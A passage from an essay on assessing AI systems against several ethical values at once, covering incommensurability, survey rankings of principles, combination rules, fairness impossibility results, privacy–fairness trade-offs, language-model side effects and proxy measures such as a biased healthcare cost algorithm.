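Other philosophers reject incommensurability. Some think one option is better but we don't know which. Others, including John Broome, think "better than" is vague in the way that "bald" is, so it can be indeterminate whether one option is better than, worse than or exactly as good as another. These disagreements matter less to an assessor than to a philosopher, because on all of these views an honest assessor may sometimes be unable to say which of two systems is more ethical.

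Even if neither system is better than the other, each may still have an overall standing. An assessor who certifies a system usually compares it with a standard, not with a competitor, and both systems can be good enough to meet that standard. The two careers in Raz's example are both good, and both are clearly better than a career in fraud.

Chang also points out that things can be comparable even if the values behind them aren't. In a passage quoted in *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, a forum post, she compares a state's policy of proportional punishment with a parking officer's merciful decision not to write a ticket. The policy does more for the state's political legitimacy, even if justice and mercy have no common measure. The comparison works because she specifies the respect in which she is comparing them. A sceptic can fairly ask in what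 respect "ethical overall" compares systems. "Acceptable to use for consumer lending" is probably a clearer standard for an assessor to apply.

### How people rank the principles

In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between imaginary AI systems. Each person pictured either getting medical treatment, applying for a bank loan or taking a course, then made eleven choices, each between two systems. Each system was labelled with four of the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues found in ethics guidelines.

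The researchers estimated how much each label affected people's choices relative to solidarity, which they set at zero. Privacy's overall estimate was 0.226, so replacing a solidarity label with a privacy label raised the odds of someone choosing a system by about 25%.

| Principle | Everyone | China | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.226 | 0.076 | 0.372 |
| Justice and fairness | 0.176 | 0.141 | 0.172 |
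| Transparency | 0.155 | 0.126 | 0.216 |
| Non-maleficence | 0.144 | 0.039 | 0.361 |
| Sustainability | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.038 |

Priorities also depended on the situation: non-maleficence mattered more in medicine, and fairness came first for loans. This isn't necessarily a disagreement about ethics, since someone could sensibly worry more about safety in a hospital than in a bank. The differences between countries are harder to explain this way.

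Individuals differed even more. Carroll and colleagues sorted participants into four groups. The largest (47%) showed hardly any preference except a slight one for responsibility. Another 32% valued almost everything moderately, 13% cared mostly about privacy, and 8% mostly about avoiding harm.

These figures warrant some caution because the basic model fits people's choices only slightly better than chance. It also assumes that the effects of the values add up independently, so it can't detect whether people value transparency more in a system that is also fair. And people who choose privacy in a survey often use services that put their privacy at risk.

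In an earlier German survey, reported in *AI-Ethics by Design*, Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021) asked people in March 2021 to rate eight versions of an AI system for detecting tax fraud on a scale from 1 to 7. One version satisfied all seven principles in the study, and the others satisfied three each. The researchers analysed the answers of 1,099 people, after excluding 104 who gave every version the same rating.

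On average, accountability mattered most, and fairness, security, privacy and accuracy mattered about equally. But this balanced average hid five groups with different priorities.

| Group | Share | Rating of the system with all seven | Ratings of the systems with three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically concerned | 31% | 6.34 | 1.91 to 2.28 |
| Indifferent | 24% | 4.40 | 3.18 to 3.54 |
| Safety concerned | 15% | 6.14 | 2.28 to 4.68 |
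| Fairness concerned | 15% | 6.05 | 2.10 to 4.52 |
| Human in the loop | 14% | 2.82 | 3.01 to 4.56 |

The last group's least favorite system was the one that met all seven principles. One principle was that the system should work without human supervision, which Kieslich and colleagues included because it might reduce bias. This group wanted a human in charge, so they saw the lack of supervision as a fault. People have to agree on what counts as a value before they can weigh the values.

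The ethically concerned group's ratings rise from about 2 for three principles to 6.34 for seven, or roughly 1.07 per additional principle. If the principles simply added up, a system that satisfied none would score about −1.1, on a scale that starts at 1. Perhaps the scale kept people from giving lower ratings, or perhaps this group thinks a system has to satisfy nearly all the principles to be any good. Nobody rated a system that satisfied four, five or six principles, so the survey can't distinguish these explanations. People may therefore disagree about how to combine values as well as how much each one matters.

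None of this shows that there is no right answer, because a survey measures what people prefer and not what matters, which is LaCroix and Luccioni's own objection to the Moral Machine. But it would be hard to avoid controversy by using the public's average weights, since in Germany fewer than a third of people had priorities resembling the average.

### How the rule can decide the result

Suppose two lending systems have scores from 0 to 1 for fairness, transparency and privacy. System A scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and System B scores 0.7 on each. Which system is better depends on how the assessor combines the scores.

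| Rule | System A | System B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.70 | 0.70 | Tie |
| Weighted sum, weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.70 | A ahead |
| Weakest link | 0.3 | 0.7 | B ahead |
| Threshold of 0.6 for every value | Fails | Passes | Only B is acceptable |
| Strict priority, fairness first | 0.9 | 0.7 | A ahead |
| Strict priority, privacy first | 0.3 | 0.7 | B ahead |
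| Veto if privacy is below 0.4 | Ruled out | Not ruled out | Only B remains |

A *weighted sum* multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Anyone who uses it assumes that enough of one value can make up for a lack of any other, at a fixed rate of exchange. With weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, an extra 0.1 of fairness makes up for losing 0.2 of privacy. System A wins whenever privacy has less than a third of the total weight. If we turn Carroll and colleagues' figures for fairness, transparency and privacy into weights, the Chinese participants' priorities put A ahead, 0.77 to 0.70, while the Australians' put B ahead, 0.70 to 0.61. (The researchers didn't intend the figures for this use, but they show that realistic differences in priorities can reverse the result.)

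Equal weights are not neutral, because the result still depends on how someone converted the measurements into scores. There is no natural way to express a privacy guarantee as a number between 0 and 1, so a second assessor could use a more generous scale on which A gets 0.5 for privacy and B gets 0.8. That would put A ahead overall, by 0.77 to 0.73, even though neither system has changed and B still has better privacy.

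A weighted sum also can't represent Chang's parity. When two things are on a par, a small improvement to one needn't make it better than the other. But if A's transparency rises from 0.90 to 0.91, its total rises above 0.70 and the tie is broken. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), Kangyu Wang argues that AI agents that choose by optimising several objectives at once have a similar problem, because their design prevents them from identifying incommensurable options.

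The *weakest-link* rule takes the lowest score, as in the persecution example, so strengths never make up for weaknesses. NIST suggests the same rule when it describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics. The rule makes sense for security, where an attacker needs only one weakness, but less sense in general. Under it, a system that scored 0.3 on everything would tie with A, and making A perfectly fair would not raise its overall score.

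A *threshold* sets a minimum for every value. This assumes that people are owed a certain level of each, whatever else they get. Auditors use a threshold when they require a disparate-impact ratio of at least 0.8. The drawback is that a small difference near the minimum can decide the result, while large differences elsewhere have no effect. If the minimum is 0.6, a system that scores 0.6 on all three values passes, but one that scores 1.0, 1.0 and 0.59 fails.

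Under *strict priority*, the assessor ranks the values and compares systems on the most important one, turning to the next only to break a tie. This assumes what the philosopher James Griffin called "trumping", where even the smallest amount of one value is worth more than any amount of another. That is hard to believe of the values on AI ethics lists. If fairness came first, a system that scored 0.71 for fairness but published all its customers' data would beat B. Griffin's weaker idea of "discontinuity", where *enough* of one value outranks any amount of another, is more plausible.

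A *veto* rules out any system that fails a particular condition. The EU's AI Act and the first stage of Ahn's assessment both use vetoes. The premise is that nothing can make up for certain wrongs. Unlike a threshold for every value, a veto can apply to a single value or to something that has no score, such as the system's purpose.

### Scoring with PageRank

Some researchers hope that an algorithm can make the combination less subjective. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* proposes a graph whose nodes come from the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and scores it with PageRank and TrustRank, two methods developed for web pages. The aim is to improve on checklists that developers fill in about their own systems.

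PageRank gives a web page a high score if other high-scoring pages link to it. In the standard version, an imaginary surfer follows a random link 85% of the time and jumps to a random page the other 15%. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there. TrustRank restricts the jumps to pages that people have judged trustworthy, so trust spreads outwards from them. Applied to ethics, these methods could reflect how requirements depend on one another, as accountability depends on transparency. A simple checklist ignores these dependencies.

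But someone has to draw the links and choose which nodes to trust at the start. Suppose a graph contains only fairness, transparency and privacy. If each links to the other two, standard PageRank gives each a score of 33%. If fairness and privacy link only to transparency, and transparency links back to both, transparency gets 49% and the others get 26% each. An assessor who used these scores as weights would put A ahead of B. If the assessor made privacy the central node instead, B would rank first. The calculation is objective once the graph exists, but whoever draws the graph has already made much of the ethical judgement.

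### Verdicts that survive a change of rule

If a system C scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, then A and B are both better than C on every value. C can't rank ahead of either under any positive weights, the weakest-link rule, a threshold or any order of priority. So an assessor who can't rank A against B can still advise the bank not to use C, and this partial ranking may be all the bank needs.

This reasoning assumes that more of each value is always better. The persecuting state's face recognition is an exception, because making it more accurate for the minority made it worse. Such clear results also become rarer as the list of values grows. If scores were random and unrelated, one of two systems would score higher on all three values a quarter of the time, but on all eleven of Jobin and colleagues' principles only about one time in a thousand. Real scores are probably related, since a careful developer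 tends to do well on several values, but many comparisons would still have no clear winner.

People can agree on a ranking without agreeing on exact weights. If everyone accepts that privacy should have between 10% and 30% of the total weight, A beats B throughout that range, with a score between 0.72 and 0.84. They also have to agree to use a weighted sum and on how to score privacy.

Vetoes can also produce agreement among people who weigh values differently. Someone who cares mostly about privacy and someone who cares mostly about fairness can both reject a system that kills old people for food. Choosing vetoes is itself an ethical judgement, so appealing to them won't persuade anyone who doubts all moral claims, but it should persuade someone who doubts only that values share a scale, because applying a veto doesn't require a shared scale.

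Another reply to the sceptic is practical: the bank has to do something. A commenter on *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, a forum post about incommensurability and AI safety, finds incommensurability implausible because any action seems to involve some trade-off between the values. A bank that chooses A does give up some privacy for more fairness and transparency, but its choice doesn't prove that A was better, any more than becoming a lawyer proves that law was better than music. On the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, two things are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. The bank can decide to use neither A nor B, but if they are on a par it may choose either, and the important questions are then who should make the choice and whether they can explain it to borrowers.

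Suppose the sceptic is half right, and there are facts about how well a system meets each value but no common scale for combining them. A supervisor could still find the bank's model unacceptable because it has a failing that rules it out whatever its other merits, or unjustified because an available alternative is better in every respect. The supervisor could also find it acceptable for consumer lending because it meets every minimum and no serious objection remains, and reach the same verdict about a competitor's very different model. But an overall score of 0.78 would mean little without the weights and scales used to calculate it. A bank that advertised its model as the most ethical on the market would have to show that the model beat every competitor on every value, or defend the rule used to rank it first.

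## Whether all the values can be met at once

If no system can meet every value on a list, the claim that meeting them all makes a system ethical has no counterexamples, but nobody can use it to approve a system either. How serious this problem is depends on why the values conflict. Some conflicts follow from arithmetic, so no engineer can remove them. Others arise from the limits of current methods or data, and may shrink as those improve.

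### Conflicts within fairness

The best-established conflict occurs within a single value. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions that a fair risk score might have to satisfy. If the bank's model gives each applicant a probability of default, the conditions are:

- Calibration: in each group, 20% of the applicants with a score of 20% default, and likewise for every other score.
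- Balance among defaulters: people who default have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance among repayers: people who repay have the same average score in both groups.

All three are reasonable. Without calibration, a score of 20% would mean different things for different groups, and loan officers would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. Without balance among repayers, reliable people in one group would look riskier than equally reliable people in the other.

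Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a model can satisfy all three only if perfect prediction is possible or the two groups default at the same rate. The core of the reason fits in a few lines. Let p be a group's default rate, x the average score of its defaulters and y the average score of its repayers. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p:

p × x + (1 − p) × y = p

Rearranging gives

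y = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − x)

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. But if the groups have different default rates, p / (1 − p) differs between them, so the equation can hold for both groups only if y and 1 − x are both zero. Every defaulter then has a score of 100% and every repayer a score of 0%, so the predictions are perfect.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to satisfying all three conditions only when its predictions are nearly perfect or default rates are nearly equal. Their results apply to human loan officers as well as to algorithms.

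### A worked example

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found a similar conflict in the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica objected that its false positive rate was higher for Black defendants than for white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both claims could be true, because equal reliability leads to unequal error rates when the groups reoffend at different rates.

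The argument uses four quantities. In the bank's case, where the model flags applicants it expects to default, they are:

- p, the base rate: the share of a group that would default
- PPV, the positive predictive value: the share of flagged applicants who would default
- FNR, the false negative rate: the share of defaulters whom the model fails to flag
- FPR, the false positive rate: the share of repayers whom the model wrongly flags

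In a group of N people, pN would default, and the model flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so for every correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones. Multiplying gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N repayers gives

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different prevalence (p), their false positive rates (FPR) generally have to differ. Suppose each group has 2,000 people, a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.3.

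| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| People who would default | 1,000 | 400 |
| Of these, correctly flagged | 700 | 280 |
| People who would repay | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Of these, wrongly flagged | 175 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | about 4.4% |

If the bank refuses everyone the model flags, an applicant who would repay is four times as likely to be turned down in group A as in group B. That fails the test of Hardt and colleagues, who compare approval rates among people who repay. The bank could equalise the rates by wrongly flagging 280 people in group B instead of 70, but then only half the people it flagged in group B would default, compared with 80% in group A. Or it could equalise them by flagging far fewer people in group A, but to keep its flags equally reliable it would have to miss 82.5% of that group's defaulters.

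The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the model never flags anyone wrongly. In the second case, the false positive rate is zero in both groups, even if the model misses some defaulters. The conflict can also be too small to matter. For example, with base rates of 5% and 4%, the same PPV and FNR give false positive rates of about 0.9% and 0.7%.

In Chouldechova's COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate are equal for both groups, that difference alone makes the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. But "reoffending" in these data means a new arrest, so heavier policing of one group could account for part of the difference in reoffending rates.

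A defender of lists can accept all this and still deny that fairness is impossible. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". If so, a fair lender has to pass only the statistical test that suits the decision. This is a good reply, but someone has to choose the test, and a rejected applicant may have good reasons to prefer another.

In practice, misunderstandings and company priorities, which can be changed, may be bigger obstacles than the theorems. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who work on AI software. Some of them initially confused fairness with accuracy, and their teams often gave it a lower priority than deadlines, missing features and the model's performance.

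### Privacy and small groups

Privacy and fairness can also conflict because of how engineers train private models. As a neural network trains, each example produces a gradient, which is roughly the adjustment that would make the model better at that example. In differentially private training, engineers clip any gradient above a fixed size, so that no one person can change the model much, and then add random noise.

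Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, showed that differential privacy can reduce a model's accuracy far more for small groups than for large ones. They trained a model to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500. Trained without differential privacy, the model recognised 99% of 2s and 97% of 8s. Trained with it, at an ε of about 6, the model recognised 98% of 2s but only 77% of 8s.

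Each batch of 256 images had only two or three 8s. Their gradients were at first at least four times as large as those of the common digits, so clipping reduced them more. Clipping alone lowered accuracy on 8s to 93%, but most of the loss came from combining clipping with noise. Private training also reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces and for tweets in African-American English.

*Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) derives both causes mathematically for a simple type of network. Groups with larger gradients lose more to clipping, and the error due to privacy falls as a group's share of the data rises.

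Later experiments gave more mixed results. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, tested six datasets at ε = 5. With the settings that worked best without privacy, private training significantly widened the accuracy gap between groups on four of them. Choosing settings for the private model narrowed the gap on three datasets but fully removed the damage on only one. The results also depended on the measure. On data about law students, for example, the accuracy gap didn't grow, but a gap in another performance measure did.

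The most encouraging result comes from Google DeepMind's *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023). Berrada, De and colleagues took a model already trained on 14 million public images and trained it on chest X-rays with differential privacy. On one set of X-rays, its AUC (a measure of how well it ranks patients with a condition above those without) was 89.24%, compared with 89.97% without privacy. Differences in performance between groups by age, sex and race were no larger on average than in models trained without privacy.

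These figures are for ε = 8, which is a weak formal guarantee. It allows one person's record to make a result almost 3,000 times as likely, compared with 2.7 times at ε = 1. At ε = 1 the AUC fell to 86.34%, which is still useful. The guarantee also doesn't protect anyone who appears in the public images.

Better engineering can therefore remove much, but not all, of this conflict. Suppose the bank wants to publish a group's default rate privately. The standard method adds noise with a typical size of 1/(nε), where n is the number of people in the group, and no method with the same guarantee can do much better. At ε = 1, the noise is about 0.01 percentage points for a group of 10,000 and a full percentage point for a group of 100. Strict privacy does make it harder to learn about small groups, but the added error shrinks quickly as the groups get larger.

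### Testing for fairness without sensitive data

A bank that never asks about ethnicity protects its applicants' privacy in one respect, but it can't calculate a disparate-impact ratio for ethnic groups. Boufaied and colleagues describe earlier research, including a survey of 267 machine-learning practitioners, which found that limited demographic data made researchers' fairness measures hard to apply. Correcting unfairness can require the same data. Demelius and colleagues note that two methods for reducing the unequal effects of privacy-preserving training require data on each person's group during training.

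An independent auditor could partly solve this by holding the ethnicity data, comparing them with the bank's decisions and releasing only noisy approval rates. With 10,000 applicants in each group and ε = 1 for each rate, the noise would barely change the ratio. Applicants would still have to trust the auditor with their records, so they would give up some privacy, but much less than if the bank's own staff could see everyone's ethnicity.

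### How common are these conflicts?

Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, drew on published research to compile a catalogue of ten interactions between six properties: accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency. (Robustness means performing well in unfamiliar conditions or under attack.)

| Properties | How they interact |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and robustness | Defending against attacks tends to raise accuracy when training data are scarce and lower it when they are plentiful |
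| Accuracy and fairness | Fairness usually costs accuracy |
| Accuracy and privacy | Privacy usually costs a little accuracy, but more for small groups |
| Accuracy and explainability | Models that are easier to explain may be less accurate |
| Fairness and robustness | Defending against attacks can widen gaps between groups, but making a text classifier robust to changes of wording can make it fairer |
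| Fairness and privacy | Differential privacy tends to reduce fairness, though special models can limit this |
| Fairness and transparency | Openness exposes unfairness, but can also help people exploit the system |
| Privacy and robustness | One method can provide both |
| Transparency and explainability | Explainability can help with transparency |
| Transparency with privacy and robustness | Published details can help someone identify people in the data or attack the system |

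Several of the interactions in the catalogue are helpful or could go either way, so it doesn't support the idea that values always conflict. It also doesn't show how common conflict is, because Sanderson and colleagues chose properties that researchers had already studied together. They left out accountability, partly because it is hard to quantify.

Their conclusion that incorporating fairness never improves accuracy, under any definition of fairness, is too strong. One of their own definitions counts a model as fairest if it has the lowest error rate for the most people, which they equate with maximising overall accuracy. By that definition, improving fairness can't reduce overall accuracy.

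The conflict between transparency and privacy often depends on who gets the information. If the bank published its training data so that anyone could check the model, it would expose its customers' private information. Sanderson and colleagues suggest giving fuller access to trusted parties, such as auditors, and less to everyone else. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) give a similar example in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, where audit logs make an organisation more accountable but create privacy risks. They teach engineers and ethics reviewers to look for measures that serve several requirements at once, but accept that some tensions will remain.

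### Side effects in language models

Language models provide another kind of evidence, because researchers can change one property and measure the effect on the others. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried to reduce stereotyping by gender, race, religion or profession in ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used four techniques, ranging from editing the model's weights to telling it to avoid stereotypes. Their score combined how well a model avoided stereotypes with how well it told sensible sentences from irrelevant ones.

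Across 160 experiments, the score for the targeted kind of bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases. Scores for other kinds of bias got significantly worse in 31.5% of tests. But many of these declines don't show that two values conflict, because the attempt to reduce bias also failed on the kind it targeted. Attempts to reduce stereotyping about professions, for instance, lowered the score for professions by an average of 3.16 points out of 100.

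Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, provide better evidence of a trade-off, because their training did bring improvements. They trained Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to avoid gender bias, then tested them on nine attributes, including age, race and disability. Half the test questions don't contain enough information to answer. For example, parents are choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the model is asked which one is good. The correct response is that there isn't enough information to tell.

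Across all questions, accuracy improved for most attributes. But on the unanswerable questions, all three models became significantly less accurate about physical appearance, and accuracy also declined for sexual orientation and disability. An auditor who looked only at the combined results would have missed these declines.

The largest effect was on privacy. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) trained five OpenAI models and Llama 3 8B on 3,000 office tasks. In one version of the training data, the assistant used the person's emails and files whenever they seemed relevant, and in the other it asked first. The assistant completed the tasks equally well in both versions, and neither version contained any privacy violations.

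Goel and colleagues then tested the models on 493 unrelated scenarios about sharing personal information. The models that had learned to help without asking lost 70.2% of their accuracy on average, while those that had learned to ask first lost less than 1.5%. Training on ordinary conversations from customer service or emotional support had a milder effect, reducing accuracy by 17% to 24% in two of the models, while their results on a standard safety test changed by no more than 2%.

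Goel and colleagues describe helpfulness and privacy as in structural tension. Their own comparison suggests a weaker conclusion, since examples of an assistant that asked permission were just as effective for the tasks and did almost no damage to its judgement about privacy. Asking makes the assistant less convenient, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than losing most of that judgement.

Researchers can also steer a model without retraining it, by strengthening or removing a pattern in its internal activity that corresponds to some behaviour. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested five steering methods on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering the models to make fewer false or unsupported statements shifted their political views unpredictably, by as much as 25% to the right or 28% to the left.

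Across the experiments, social behaviours such as flattery, along with moral and political judgements, typically changed by more than 10 percentage points in Llama and about 5 in the other models. Reasoning changed by less than 2 points. Some experiments deliberately removed the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, so not all the side effects came from attempts to improve a model. Steering only when a prompt seemed to call for it generally reduced the side effects, but it worked poorly for bias.

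Side effects aren't inevitable. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), steering sycophancy (giving in to the user) left genuine agreement almost unchanged. In long conversations with Qwen3-30B, steering sycophancy affected it 13 times as much as steering genuine agreement did, and neither changed how much the model praised people. Most models in these experiments are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the effects may differ in size in current systems. Chand and colleagues found that smaller models generally lost more coherence.

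### Telling the limits apart

A single working example can show that two values don't conflict mathematically. The private X-ray models show that private training doesn't have to widen the gaps between groups, and the assistants that asked permission show that training a model to be helpful doesn't have to ruin its judgement about privacy. But even if every attempt to combine two values fails, engineers may not have found the right method yet, so establishing a mathematical limit requires a proof, like the one by Kleinberg and colleagues.

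Other conflicts, which are neither mathematical nor technical, require someone to decide which value matters more. In one of Prégent and Grinbaum's training exercises, a user tells a chatbot that they are panicking and asks it to keep the conversation private. Should the chatbot alert a doctor or a parent? Better predictions of the danger to the user would help, but if the danger is real, protecting the user may still mean breaking their confidence.

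### What conflict does to each sense of "met"

If meeting a value means passing a threshold, a conflict between values matters only when the thresholds are demanding. Suppose a regulator requires that flags be equally reliable for groups A and B, that both groups have a false negative rate of 30%, and that their false positive rates be within five percentage points of each other. The model in the worked example fails because its false positive rates are 13 points apart. A better model with a PPV of 0.92 would pass, because its false positive rates would be about 6.1% and 1.5%.

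But if the regulator required the lower false positive rate to be at least 0.8 times the higher one, the better model would fail too. With these base rates, group A's false positive rate is always four times group B's, unless the model makes no false positives. So engineers can satisfy one version of the rule, but the other is practically impossible to meet. If the regulator relaxed the thresholds until ordinary models passed, the sufficiency claim would be usable but less plausible, because passing would guarantee less.

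If "met" means maximised, even a small conflict between values stops any system from qualifying. The private X-ray model would fail because it lost some AUC, though less than one percentage point. The sufficiency claim would then apply to almost no system that anyone would want to build.

Conflict between values matters least if meeting a value means satisfying it as far as one should, given the others. A bank could then meet fairness even with false positive rates that differ between groups, if it had good reasons to care more about keeping its flags equally reliable. But the measures can't establish that those reasons are good. The bank would have to defend them to the people its choice harms, such as a reliable applicant from group A whom it refused.

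## How attention to one value misleads

Because values can conflict and each has its own specialists, developers often work on one at a time. A system that does well on that value may then look better overall than it is. Datta, Nissani and colleagues (2022), in *Tensions Between the Proxies of Human Values in AI*, trace the problem to how researchers measure values. Fairness, privacy and transparency are broad ideas, so computer scientists replace them with proxies, quantities that a program can calculate, such as the gap between two groups' approval rates. Datta and colleagues argue that a good result on a proxy gives the false impression that the value itself is part of the system.

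Differential privacy is an example, because its guarantee doesn't cover which personal data a company collects or who else gets them. In a survey that Datta and colleagues cite, 64% of American adults were uncomfortable with outside research groups having their personal data, even to improve society. A company could still give such groups the data, train a model on the same data at ε = 1 and truthfully advertise the model's privacy guarantee.

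### When the measure replaces the value

The best-documented case comes from American healthcare. Many hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, these algorithms assess about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers et al., 2019) studied one of the most widely used, drawing on the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

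The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year without using race, and the hospital automatically put forward anyone in the top 3% of scores. A given score corresponded to nearly the same costs in both groups, but to different levels of illness.

| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
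| Cost in the next year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic illnesses, at the cut-off for the programme | 4.8 | 3.8 |

An auditor who checked the predictions against costs would have found little wrong. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Whatever the reason, the algorithm rated people who needed care but didn't get it as healthier than they were.

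To estimate the effect, they simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models on the hospital's data, each to predict something different, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

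| What the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital that mainly wanted to save money could defend the first row, and Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting costs was reasonable. So the choice of what to predict depends partly on the programme's purpose, and a fairness measure can't determine that purpose.

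*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have cleared the model, because cost is reliable and well measured. That is probably true of the checks people were running. But Obermeyer and colleagues found the problem with an ordinary calibration test that used illness instead of cost as the outcome. The important step was to ask what the score was supposed to mean. Later work has made this step easier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a tool that compares possible targets using a sample of 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data.

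More data doesn't necessarily help if a model is trained to predict the wrong thing. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, trained two models to predict costs, using a synthetic version of the hospital's data that Obermeyer and colleagues released. One model had 150 inputs, including past costs and demographics, and the other had only the 128 that described current health. The smaller model selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. If two patients are equally ill and more has been spent on one of them, past costs help to predict who will cost more next year but may not help much to predict who will be sicker.

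In *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026) recommend starting with every potentially relevant variable, including sensitive ones. Postcodes, job histories and spending patterns carry much of the same information as race, so a lender that removes race from its model may only seem to have dealt with discrimination.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that extra information generally helps when the proxy differs from the true target only by random error. Problems arise when the error is systematic, as it was with healthcare costs. A bank therefore needs to know what its target leaves out before it can tell which inputs to drop.

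### Equality by making people worse off

A system can also satisfy a measure of fairness by harming people. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down. In an extreme example from the mulching satire, engineers even out the risks between groups by killing more people. Ordinary software can do something similar, because developers usually look for the most accurate model among those that treat the groups equally.

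Suppose a model approves every loan applicant who is more likely than not to repay. It approves 600 of the 1,000 applicants in group A and 500 of the 1,000 in group B. An engineer then has to equalise the approval rates with as few extra mistakes as possible. Changing decisions near the cut-off adds the fewest mistakes on average, because those applicants are about as likely to repay as not.

Say the 50 refused applicants in group B who are closest to the cut-off have a 47.5% chance of repaying. Approving one of them is right 47.5% of the time, and refusing is right 52.5% of the time, so approving all 50 adds 2.5 mistakes on average. The next 50 have a 42.5% chance of repaying, and approving them adds another 7.5. If the pattern in group A is the mirror image, the options are:

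| How the engineer equalises the rates | Approved in A | Approved in B | Extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve more of B | 600 | 600 | 10 |
| Meet in the middle | 550 | 550 | 5 |
| Refuse more of A | 500 | 500 | 10 |

All three options satisfy the measure perfectly, and the engineer's method picks the middle one. Fifty people in group A lose loans they would probably have repaid. This doesn't help group B, which gets 50 extra loans instead of the 100 it would have got if the engineer had left group A alone.

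The harm is more obvious in medicine. Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a system that predicts lung cancer but misses more cases in Black patients than in white ones. The developers can flag more Black patients, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. If a gap remains when any further false alarms would be unacceptable, they can close it only by missing more cancers in white patients, which doesn't help any Black patients.

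Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code, with minor changes, from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. On standard datasets, the methods raised the worse-off group's results and lowered the better-off group's. Mittelstadt and colleagues also cite a review of fairness methods in computer vision, which found that most narrowed the gap between groups by lowering average performance for every group.

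Levelling down is sometimes justified. If a university has a fixed number of places, admitting more of one group means admitting fewer of another. It can also be a form of protest. When opponents sued to stop Benton County, Oregon, from marrying same-sex couples, the county suspended all marriage licences until the state's law was settled, and gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. But detecting one patient's cancer doesn't usually use up another patient's diagnosis. (If a hospital is short of scanners, it might.)

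Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates as a remedy. A regulator could require a system to find at least 80% of future cancers in every group, so that developers would gain nothing by missing more cancers in the better-served group. This seems a clear improvement for cancer screening, but someone still has to choose the minimum. A system that found 95% of cancers in white patients and 80% in Black patients would also pass, so anyone who thinks such a gap is unfair in itself will also want to limit it.

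### Fairness rules that hurt people later

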